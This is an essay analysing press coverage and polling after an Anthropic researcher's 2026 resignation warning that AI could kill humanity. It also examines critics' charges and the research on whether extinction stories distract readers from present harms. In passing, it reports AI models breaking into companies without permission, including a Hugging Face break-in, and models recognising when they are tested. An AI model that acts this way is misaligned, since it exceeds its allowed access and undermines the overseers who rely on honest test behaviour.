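The rest of the thread, which The Week's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) quotes at length, got less attention. In it, Coxon discussed why people who fear a technology keep building it. He thought that many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful about agreements between American laboratories to slow down, and thought the Hugging Face break-in had made them more viable. He wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary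 ban on improving model capabilities".

Coxon had apparently arranged the timing with a newspaper. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* also credits the *Journal* with the first report. Skeptics saw a coordinated campaign, but paddo saw an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and holds it until an agreed time. Arranging coverage in advance doesn't show that a warning is insincere.

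An Associated Press story, which MPR News ran as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), reported that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight". But X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. By September 13 the first post had 169 million views and 790,000 likes. Jan Leike's 2024 post about his resignation from OpenAI, which carried a similar warning, had about 6 million views.

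We can only guess why this one spread so much further. Forlini (2026), in the *Fortune* commentary *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks the Hugging Face break-in had given people a tangible example of AI going wrong when they were already worried about jobs and data centers. paddo attributes the spread to Coxon's colleagues, several of whom said publicly that he was right. Most of the views almost certainly came after the first of those replies, which is consistent with paddo's explanation but doesn't prove it.

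### What his colleagues and his chief executive said

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same evening, about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the posting times encoded in X's post numbers. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his reply in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

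Hubinger also called the risk from current models "low". The Straits Times reported this, but VandeHei and Allen did not, although they told readers that nobody was warning of an imminent threat.

The 10% estimate is a personal degree of belief, like every extinction probability. The statement about the missing plan is more useful to a reporter, because Hubinger leads research on the problem and would know if a plan existed.

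Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ..." (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, *Fortune*). Marks and a third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

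paddo adds Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to the list of people who confirmed the account, because Pachocki had called for "extreme caution". But Nolan dates Pachocki's essay to the Sunday before, two days before Coxon resigned. (The Straits Times gives September 13, which is impossible in a story published on September 9.) Pachocki shared some of Coxon's worries, but he wasn't answering him.

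Anthropic's press office told CBS that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Dario Amodei went much further. On September 12 he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which opened with recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on better models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little unfair, since in July Amodei had already joined more than 1,000 technology workers in asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. Still, a story that quoted only his sentence to CNN would leave readers thinking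 that he and Coxon wanted the same thing.

### Three years, four months or six weeks

Outlets and critics have given very different figures for how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He had written that he spent "the last three years" on research at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The AP repeated this accurately, if ambiguously. *Fortune* then ran an updated version of the AP story under a headline that attributed his resignation to "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". The story itself, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), doesn't support that. Nolan's article in *Fortune* the day before had correctly described his work as "first at OpenAI and more recently at Anthropic", though it put the resignation on a Monday instead of a Tuesday.

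The best source is Coxon himself, in an interview with Axios. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees don't own their stock outright until they have stayed for six, so he left without any.

paddo cites a report in the Daily Caller that he joined in July, along with critics who say he lasted six weeks. Neither fits the rest of his account. Someone who started on July 1 would have been there for less than ten weeks on September 8, and would have been nearly four months away from vesting. No outlet seems to have published Anthropic's own record of his start date, so four months is his word, but it is at least consistent with the other things he said.

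Some of the coverage also misreported Coxon's equity. The headline on the Axios interview said that he "gave up his equity", and Forlini wrote that he gave up his shares, but he gave up only the prospect of shares. According to *Fortune*'s commentary, this protects him from the charge of profiting from Anthropic's stock market launch. That is correct, but Mills reports that Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, which was preparing its own launch. Bode, the critic of "CEO said a thing" journalism, writes that Coxon had already made "a small fortune". The OpenAI equity makes this plausible, but nobody has published its value. Leaving cost Coxon something, but outsiders can't tell how much or whether he could easily afford it.

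### What happened to "could"

Coxon and Hubinger both wrote that AI "could" kill people. In 11 headlines from nine outlets that mention AI killing people or wiping out humanity, editors included "could" every time. Examples include *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026), from the entertainment site TheWrap; *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The National; and CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. Even the excitable Raw Story included the word, after the colon in *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026). These 11 headlines are not a representative sample, but they compare well with *The New York Times*' 2023 headline on the extinction statement, which left out "might".

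Some outlets dropped the qualification in the text below the headline. The Week's summary said the AI race was "accelerating towards human extinction by the end of the decade", as if that outcome were settled. The Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) referred to "a technology that poses existential risks to humanity" without attributing the claim to anyone. This wording is milder, because "risk" allows that the harm may not happen, but it presents a disputed claim as background.

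The word "could" makes a sentence less clear when it appears next to a percentage. CBS News' video summary for *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization without permission, company says* reported that a researcher had said "AI could kill all humans" and had given it "a more than 10% chance within the next decade". A viewer might reasonably ask whether the 10% applies to the killing or to the possibility of it. Hubinger, the researcher, meant the killing. A clearer version would be that he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years. "Will" is accurate there because the percentage already expresses the doubt.

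The coverage preserved the word "could" more accurately than it did dates and attributions. Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, gives an altered deadline inside quotation marks. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* attributed Hubinger's personal time frame to Anthropic.

| What the person wrote | What the outlet published | Effect |
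|---|---|---|
| Coxon: "gambling with our lives" | "playing with our lives" (The Straits Times) | Suggests carelessness more than a bet |
| Coxon: "by the end of the decade" | "Within a Decade" (Williamson) | Adds about six years |
| Hubinger: "within the next decade" | "before the decade is over" (Raw Story) | Removes about six years |
| Coxon: "the people building AI" | "some working on AI development" (MPR News) | Makes the belief sound rarer |
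| Hubinger: "I personally think" | "his company believes" (The Information) | Makes the estimate official |

The third change matters most because, if the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% over four. Raw Story was summarizing an Axios article by VandeHei and Allen, who made the same slip. Their opening sentence said three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

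Several outlets also overstated Hubinger's seniority. AFP called him a "safety executive", and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) called him "a serving executive". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) carried a summary that called the episode "Anthropic's warning", although the company's own statement was about its safeguards and was much more reassuring. Stanciuc, otherwise among the most careful writers on the story, pointed out that Coxon had called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

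These faults come from people working fast. Bode's charge was different: that the press had presented software as aware and about to kill everyone. The stories from AP, AFP, Axios and *Fortune* contain no claim that software had become conscious, and their predictions are about systems that nobody has built yet. Coxon did tell Mills that models "know when they're being tested". Anthropic has also reported that models recognize tests, but doing so doesn't require feelings or a self.

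Bode also says Coxon believes that software has "gone sentient, slipped its leash" and is already contemplating mass killing, a belief Bode calls documentably false. Coxon doesn't claim in the posts that software is sentient. The claim that it has slipped its leash is partly true, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real companies that summer.

Bode has a stronger case against *The New York Times*. By his account, the paper told listeners that Coxon had taken part in a whistleblower "rebellion" that would "change everything", and nobody could have known in September that it would.

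### The charge of advertising

Bode argues more broadly that talk of doom benefits companies by letting them overstate what their software can do, helping to justify protectionist laws, distancing executives from their own bad choices, and distracting the public from less fantastic harms such as pollution and damage to workers. The science writer Philip Ball, Natasha Lennard of The Intercept and the media scholar Michael Serazio have also argued, with different emphases, that such warnings advertise the technology or draw attention away from the harm it does now.

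One of Coxon's posts does read like advertising. He promised "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", and an investor who believed him would want to own part of the company.

Hubinger's reply is much harder to use as marketing. A car maker would not sell more cars because its head of brakes announced that the brakes for next year's model don't exist yet. The reply could still help Anthropic indirectly, since the company has long presented itself as the responsible one, and candor about danger supports that image. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely took the post as either a disastrous gaffe or calculated "fear marketing", weeks before a launch that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Both readings can't be right, and if even a gaffe counts as marketing, then any statement would.

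Little evidence is available on how the warning affected Anthropic financially. The Information thought it might complicate the stock market launch. Companies going public must disclose their risks, and Nolan noted that Anthropic and OpenAI might have to include existential ones. A researcher could learn more by comparing Anthropic's sales and job applications before and after September 8 than by theorizing about motives.

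Critics cited by VandeHei and Allen say that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that only dominant companies can meet. Licensing might well work like that. But Senator Bernie Sanders, the politician who took up Coxon's warning most eagerly, wants to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A pause would preserve the leaders' position but remove the growth that justifies a $2 trillion valuation. Companies that use fear to get favorable rules therefore risk getting a pause or a ban instead.

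There seems to be no count of how many technology executives talk about extinction. Axios lists Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%, and Amodei, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is not the same as extinction. Sam Altman made alarming remarks days before Coxon resigned. These men run some of the most prominent laboratories, so journalists quote them often. The great majority of companies selling AI have no comparable statements on record, and existential threat was not among the top four storylines that CARMA counted in early 2026.

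The official line at the two companies Coxon left was reassuring. According to Nolan, executives at both had been arguing that more capable models also follow their users' intentions better. Coxon complained that leaders sound calmer in the press than in private. If he is right, the publicity theory is wrong about at least these leaders, who understate their worries in public rather than exaggerate them. Reporters should also be careful with quotations from the other side. A remark dismissing the thread as "outlandish" circulated under the name of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, but paddo could find no primary source for it.

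Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no distraction effect when they tested for it on readers, though the worry is reasonable. In this episode, concern about AI's present harms may instead have drawn attention to the risk of extinction. Forlini thought anger about data centers and jobs had prepared people to listen, and Axios noted that Americans were souring on AI over power bills long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

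None of this settles whether the danger is real, because a warning can be both correct and good for business, as advertisements for smoke alarms usually are.

### The worldview behind the warning

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, complains instead that reporters quote people who warn about superintelligence without explaining what those people believe about the future. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, whose supporters hope to redesign human beings with technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live millions of years from now.

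On this account, those who want to build superintelligence quickly and those who fear it often want the same future, one of vastly enhanced or digital beings, and disagree mainly about how to get there safely. This makes the word "extinction" ambiguous. Someone might consider it a catastrophe if AI killed everybody next year but a triumph if digital successors gradually replaced humanity. Readers who hear "we must avoid extinction" will assume that the speaker wants people like them to go on existing, and Torres thinks reporters ought to check whether the speaker means that.

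The complaint is true of this coverage. AP, AFP, Axios and *Fortune* reported Coxon's age, job and shares, and Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI, but did not mention these movements, which influenced many of the founders of the field of AI safety. A reporter could easily have asked Coxon or Hubinger what a good outcome would look like and whether it includes ordinary humans living ordinary lives, and the answer might have been news.

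But the same stories give no evidence that Coxon belongs to any of the movements, and his former employer isn't enough reason to assume he does. Someone can share his stated worry, that AI could kill everyone now alive, without holding an unusual philosophy. Sanders shares it, and he is not a transhumanist. Where someone got an idea can explain why they noticed a danger before others did, or why they imagined one, but it can't show whether the danger is real.

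### Panic, or late attention?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has argued that the press favors panic because alarm draws an audience. The headlines about Coxon only partly support her argument. AP, whose stories appear in many newspapers, ran a headline about "the dangers of AI development" that did not mention death. Where Coxon wrote "kill us all", AP's story used the milder "threaten human life".

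Her argument is stronger on the amount of coverage. Axios published at least four stories about the affair on September 9 alone, including a guide to how AI might kill everyone. An employee had described beliefs that, as Axios itself pointed out, prominent researchers had been expressing for years, but no new danger had appeared. Less dramatic AI research, such as tests of unreliable medical software, probably gets much less coverage.

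However, editors were responding to an audience that already existed. The posts had more than 100 million views by the following morning, when most newsrooms were publishing their first stories. An outlet that ignored the posts would have left those readers with only the posts themselves and the jokes in the replies. Editors could still control whether their second, third and fourth stories contained more information than the first.

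People who take the warnings seriously describe that week's coverage as overdue. Doyle (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all?* that the biggest surprise was how few people had already been aware of the danger. VandeHei and Allen had been talking to dozens of people inside the AI companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked". VandeHei and Allen thought it would be reckless not to take these insiders seriously, since they see models that the public doesn't.

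Calling the subject underreported is fair by one measure, since Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in only about 7% of the articles on AI harms up to late 2024. The subject was never hidden, though, as the 2023 statement on extinction and earlier resignations made news around the world. Doyle and Weiss-Blatt may be describing the same habit. If outlets give a subject little space for months and then run several stories on it in a day, critics can find good examples of both neglect and panic.

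### The evidence, and whether anyone asked for it

Critics who otherwise disagree agree that Coxon offered no proof. Bode writes that Coxon and the others gave "zero evidence". The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" without "actual proof and receipts", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed neither non-public information nor specific wrongdoing. Forlini, who quotes Lorenz and Krietzberg, wanted emails, screenshots and examples of leaders ignoring a warning. Even VandeHei and Allen conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

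That is too sweeping, because Coxon and his colleagues made several claims and supported some much better than others.

| Claim | What they offered |
|---|---|
| People at the laboratories fear that AI could kill everyone | First-hand accounts from Coxon and three serving colleagues, all under their own names |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | A statement by the person who leads its alignment science |
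| The companies are behaving irresponsibly | The existence of a race; no example of Anthropic cutting a corner |
| AI could kill everyone within a few years | Recent break-ins, models that recognize tests, and personal estimates |

Testimony is the right kind of evidence for the first claim, which is about what people in an office believe, especially since the speakers had reasons to keep quiet. But the named colleagues' statements don't show how many others agree. Nolan adds a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, though a person can sign that without expecting extinction. She also compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which researchers gave a 10% chance of a similar outcome from losing control of AI. The survey question had no deadline, so Hubinger, who was speaking only of the next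 ten years, is considerably more pessimistic than the typical respondent.

Coxon himself supplied the best evidence against the third claim. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, since "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought the companies sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about China and about each other. These statements are consistent with his first post if he regards joining the race as irresponsible in itself, but they are hard to reconcile with the word "whistleblower", which Axios used in the headline of that interview. A whistleblower reveals wrongdoing that others have hidden, and Krietzberg was right that Coxon had not done so.

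The last claim, about human extinction, inevitably has the weakest evidence because such an event has never happened. The break-ins show that models sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for, and that their makers can fail to notice. The seven posts on X did not include the several further steps needed to argue from those incidents to everyone's death.

Some of the critics overstate what was missing. Forlini complains, in her headline as well as her article, that Coxon never said what people should do, but he had suggested agreements between American laboratories and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models. Those proposals are short on detail and the public can't carry them out, but a member of Congress could start with them.

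Interviewers asked for more than the posts contained. Mills got the former employee to say how long he had worked at Anthropic, describe the state of his equity and make his admission about the company's record. CBS published an extended interview in which he explained his reasoning, and *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website, was presented as an account of how AI could wipe out the human race. AP tried to reach him and got no answer. So the charge that the press simply passed on a frightening sentence isn't true of all the coverage.

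Bode suggested that somebody should have asked Coxon whom he voted for, after Coxon praised Donald Trump's deal-making on Fox News and agreed with Trump that predictions of climate doom were overplayed. Readers would learn nothing from his vote about whether Anthropic can control its models. The climate remark is more relevant because it raises the question of what standard of evidence he applies to other people's warnings, and an interviewer could have asked him about it.

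There is little sign that reporters pressed Coxon for the kind of detail Forlini and Lorenz wanted. They could have asked which meeting or result changed his mind, how many colleagues had told him they were afraid, and whether a confidentiality agreement prevented him from saying more. They could also have asked Hubinger what a plan to align superintelligence would have to contain, and what finding would lower his estimate from 10% to 1%. Coxon did say he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, which was the most newsworthy answer any reporter got, but it appeared well down in a story about his shares.

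## What readers take from the coverage

Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic drew a huge number of views, but view counts don't show what anybody came to believe. Polls that autumn found widespread fear of AI, though Americans had been turning against the technology for months before he resigned. A large experiment on extinction stories found only small effects on readers.

### Separating the news from everything else

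People who read a lot about AI risk may worry because of what they read, or may read it because they already worry. Comparing readers with non-readers can't distinguish between these explanations. A survey experiment can test whether a text causes worry by assigning texts to participants at random. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and temperament, so any difference in their answers afterward comes from the text or from chance. But participants don't choose what they read, and most of these experiments end within minutes.

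A panel survey tracks people in ordinary life by interviewing the same people repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that between August and October the share worried about AI rises from 40% to 48% among people who followed the Coxon story, and from 36% to 41% among people who didn't. The 3-point difference between these rises is a better estimate of the story's effect than the 8-point rise. It would still be wrong if people who followed the story were also more likely to have lost work to AI that autumn.

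The cheapest way to measure how coverage affects opinion is to compare polls from before and after an event. This works best when pollsters are already interviewing the week of the event, since little else changes in a few days. Over six months, layoffs or higher power bills could change opinion as much as the coverage does.

### Ten thousand people and five headlines

Critics have long feared that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk distracts individual readers from those harms.

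Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They put each participant in one of four groups. Three groups saw five headlines with their opening text. One group's headlines were about AI's existential threats, another's were about its present dangers, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

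Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing a given outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be, though not every study included all three ratings. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
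| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the adjustment allows for the three or four that would pass that test by luck even if all 69 effects were zero.

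The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 7% of the five-point scale's range. The evidence for this effect was much weaker on the ten-point scale. Concern about present harms didn't reliably fall on any measure, and in Study 1 it rose.

The best evidence for the critics is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Study 3 didn't reproduce it. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 in Study 3 implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop of that size. The results may differ partly because half the participants in Study 2 were British, or the drop may have been due to chance.

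The article's title is a little stronger than its results, which show no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was more careful in comments published by the University of Zurich, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

### What the experiment could not test

The group that saw no headlines is a sensible baseline for measuring the effect of extinction stories, but a poor model of a news site, where a story about extinction takes space that could have gone to another story. The ratings also let participants say they were very worried about every risk at once. Ranking the risks would force them to choose, and the first two studies did include rankings, but the article's conclusion is based on the ratings.

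Some of the questions were also hard to interpret. The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause *or be capable of causing* a harm, and Hoes and Gilardi realized after Study 1 that it might mix up likelihood with impact. On the ten-point impact scale, participants scored existential risks about the same as present ones such as biased software, which probably reflects how people fill in such scales more than what they fear.

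The participants had volunteered for online studies, so their average level of worry may differ from the public's, and the finding that people worry more about present harms than existential ones may not hold for the public. This is less of a concern for the effect of the headlines, because random assignment made the four groups similar.

The experiment also lasted only one sitting, in early 2024. It can't show how years of headlines affect readers, or how people respond when the headlines follow real break-ins by AI agents.

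Stories about extinction could displace other subjects on front pages and in legislative hearings, where space and time are limited, even if every reader stayed just as worried about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the result as evidence that these stories don't distract individuals, but considers the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention unresolved.

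*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds other gaps in the distraction argument. In one version of that argument, talk of extinction inflates investment in AI, and the investment then draws attention from present harms. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the fear did increase investment, the argument would still need evidence that the investment drew attention from present harms.

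### Experiments on other kinds of story

Hoes and Gilardi told participants which harms to rate. Another way to look for distraction is to ask people to name the harms themselves, as *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) did. In its control group, nearly 80% of the answers fell into three of 17 categories: worse health, loss of a service, and privacy. Participants who read a story about the technology gave more varied answers, and those who also discussed the story gave the most varied.

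The paper measures variety with Shannon entropy, which is highest when answers are spread evenly over many categories. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts it to an equivalent number of equally common categories. By that measure, the control group named about five kinds of harm, those who read a story named between seven and eight, and those who also discussed it named 13. The stories were invented ones about medical software rather than news, but the same method would be a good way to test extinction coverage, because a reader who still rates bias as serious when asked might no longer mention it unprompted.

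Worry also doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction haven't mobilized people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and report more concern when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for communications and policy groups that want the public to engage with AI governance, so they were looking for the most effective message. Newspapers have a different purpose, so a story about extinction can be worth printing even if it mobilizes nobody.

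An October 2025 survey by YouGov for Yahoo News fits their account. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of the 1,770 American adults surveyed thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

### Whom people trust

Executives are among the people reporters quote most about AI, but few Americans trust them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some and 45% had none. A Gallup survey from May found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

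People may still believe an executive's bad news. Nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Perhaps a warning that seems to go against the speaker's interest is more convincing than a boast. Or the respondents may have reached the same view without Amodei, since six in ten also expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates.

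Americans trust politicians on AI little more than they trust executives. About four in ten trust neither party on the issue, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

These polls are much less informative about scientists and journalists, and people who distrust executives may also distrust the reporters who quote them. An experiment could compare all three by showing participants the same forecast, attributed at random to a chief executive, a professor or a newspaper. That would show whether quoting an independent expert instead of an executive changes what readers believe.

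### Did opinion move after September 8?

Polls can show a change in opinion only if they repeat the same question, and Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, has noted that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare. Four poll series allow comparisons within recent years.

| Pollster and answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute, Australia: risks outweigh benefits | 52% (2024) | 64% (2026) |
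| Gallup, US: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac, US: more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos, US: negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

The two large rises came before Coxon resigned. Gallup (2026) notes that 39% is almost the same as the 40% it recorded in 2023, so Americans had become less negative about AI and then more negative again. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that Australians were also becoming more negative about AI.

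Opinion barely moved across September. Quinnipiac called its figures "little changed" since March. The Reuters/Ipsos poll ended on September 20, twelve days after the resignation. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that its 39% was the highest since the question began in March. The poll's margin of error was 3 points. If August's poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, which is more than the rise from August. The headline's "new high" was accurate, but the increase could have been due to chance.

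Neither question was about extinction, though. Coxon's warning may have made people more afraid for humanity without changing what they thought of AI in their daily lives. Quinnipiac also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but it compared only the daily-life answers with March's. Pollsters often add a question because a subject is in the news, so they have no earlier answers to compare. YouGov did report growing worry in both countries it covered, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

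No published survey seems to have repeated the same question through October and November, so nobody can say whether any rise in September lasted.

### Jumps that never happened

A reporter who lined up different polls could find almost any trend. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five American surveys that used random samples, and his details explain several false trends:

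- Gallup found in May that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, and an ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll found in October that 57% thought it bad for society. That looks like an 18-point surge after Coxon. But Gallup let people answer that the harm and good were equal, which 52% did. Quinnipiac's question in March made people choose a side, and 55% already chose harm.
- Pew published a survey on September 16 in which 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% more excited than concerned. It looks like a response to that month's news, but Pew had done the interviews in June.
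- In May, 71% said AI was developing too fast, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). In late September, the AP's poll put the figure at 64%. Nobody should conclude that the warnings calmed people down, since the pollsters used different panels.

The extinction figures are just as easy to misuse. YouGov's 53% in October 2025 was the share who thought AI likely to destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave 63% in September 2026, and Quinnipiac's figure was 73%. These figures don't establish a steady rise, because someone can be concerned about an event that they consider unlikely. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) overstates a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. People can think something could happen without being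 terrified of it, and "now" implies a change that a single poll can't show.

Party politics may explain part of the longer trend. The share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. More coverage of extinction doesn't seem to explain this difference, because right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often in the articles that Allaham and his co-authors studied. That evidence is weak because the articles end in October 2024. President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, is a more likely influence. His position gives liberals who dislike him a reason to distrust AI and his supporters a reason to worry less about it.

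### From coverage to policy

Reporters often describe events in an order that suggests one caused the other. Quinnipiac introduced its September findings with the words "following recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described a poll as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Both phrases are accurate about the timing, but a reader will probably take them to mean that the warnings caused the fear.

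The same problem affects claims that coverage changed policy. If an official acts soon after a wave of coverage, that shows only the order of events. A bill, hearing transcript or legal complaint that quotes a warning proves that its drafters knew about the warning and found it useful. Showing that the warning made a difference would require evidence of what the drafters had planned before it, such as an earlier version of the bill.

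Most of the links from September and early October 2026 are of the weakest kind. On September 16, Common Dreams reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" on AI until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. The headline put a poll about the end of humanity next to accusations of corruption in the industry, so a reader might assume that the poll or the Coxon affair prompted him. A photo caption in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes people with signs calling for restrictions outside a New York City Council hearing on AI safety, but it doesn't give the reason for the hearing.

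Both events may have the same cause as the coverage. The Hugging Face break-in worried legislators as well as giving reporters a story, and legislators could have responded to it without reading anything about Coxon. AI companies and their employees also lobby governments directly, as the technology workers did in July when they called for a slowdown.

There is clearer evidence from 2023 that the idea of existential risk reached politicians. Besides von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament, *Big bang, low bar* mentions discussions of the risk in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. But scientists and executives may have taken the idea to those officials directly, without help from newspapers.

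Coverage may also influence law through public opinion, though not automatically. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In an AP poll, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was a highly important task for the government. Trump still argued that slowing down would help China, although 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

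Reporters could test a claim that coverage influenced a politician by asking the politician's office when he or she first took that position. If Van Hollen was already calling for mandatory safeguards before September 8, he can't have got the idea from the coverage of Coxon, though it may have given him a larger audience.
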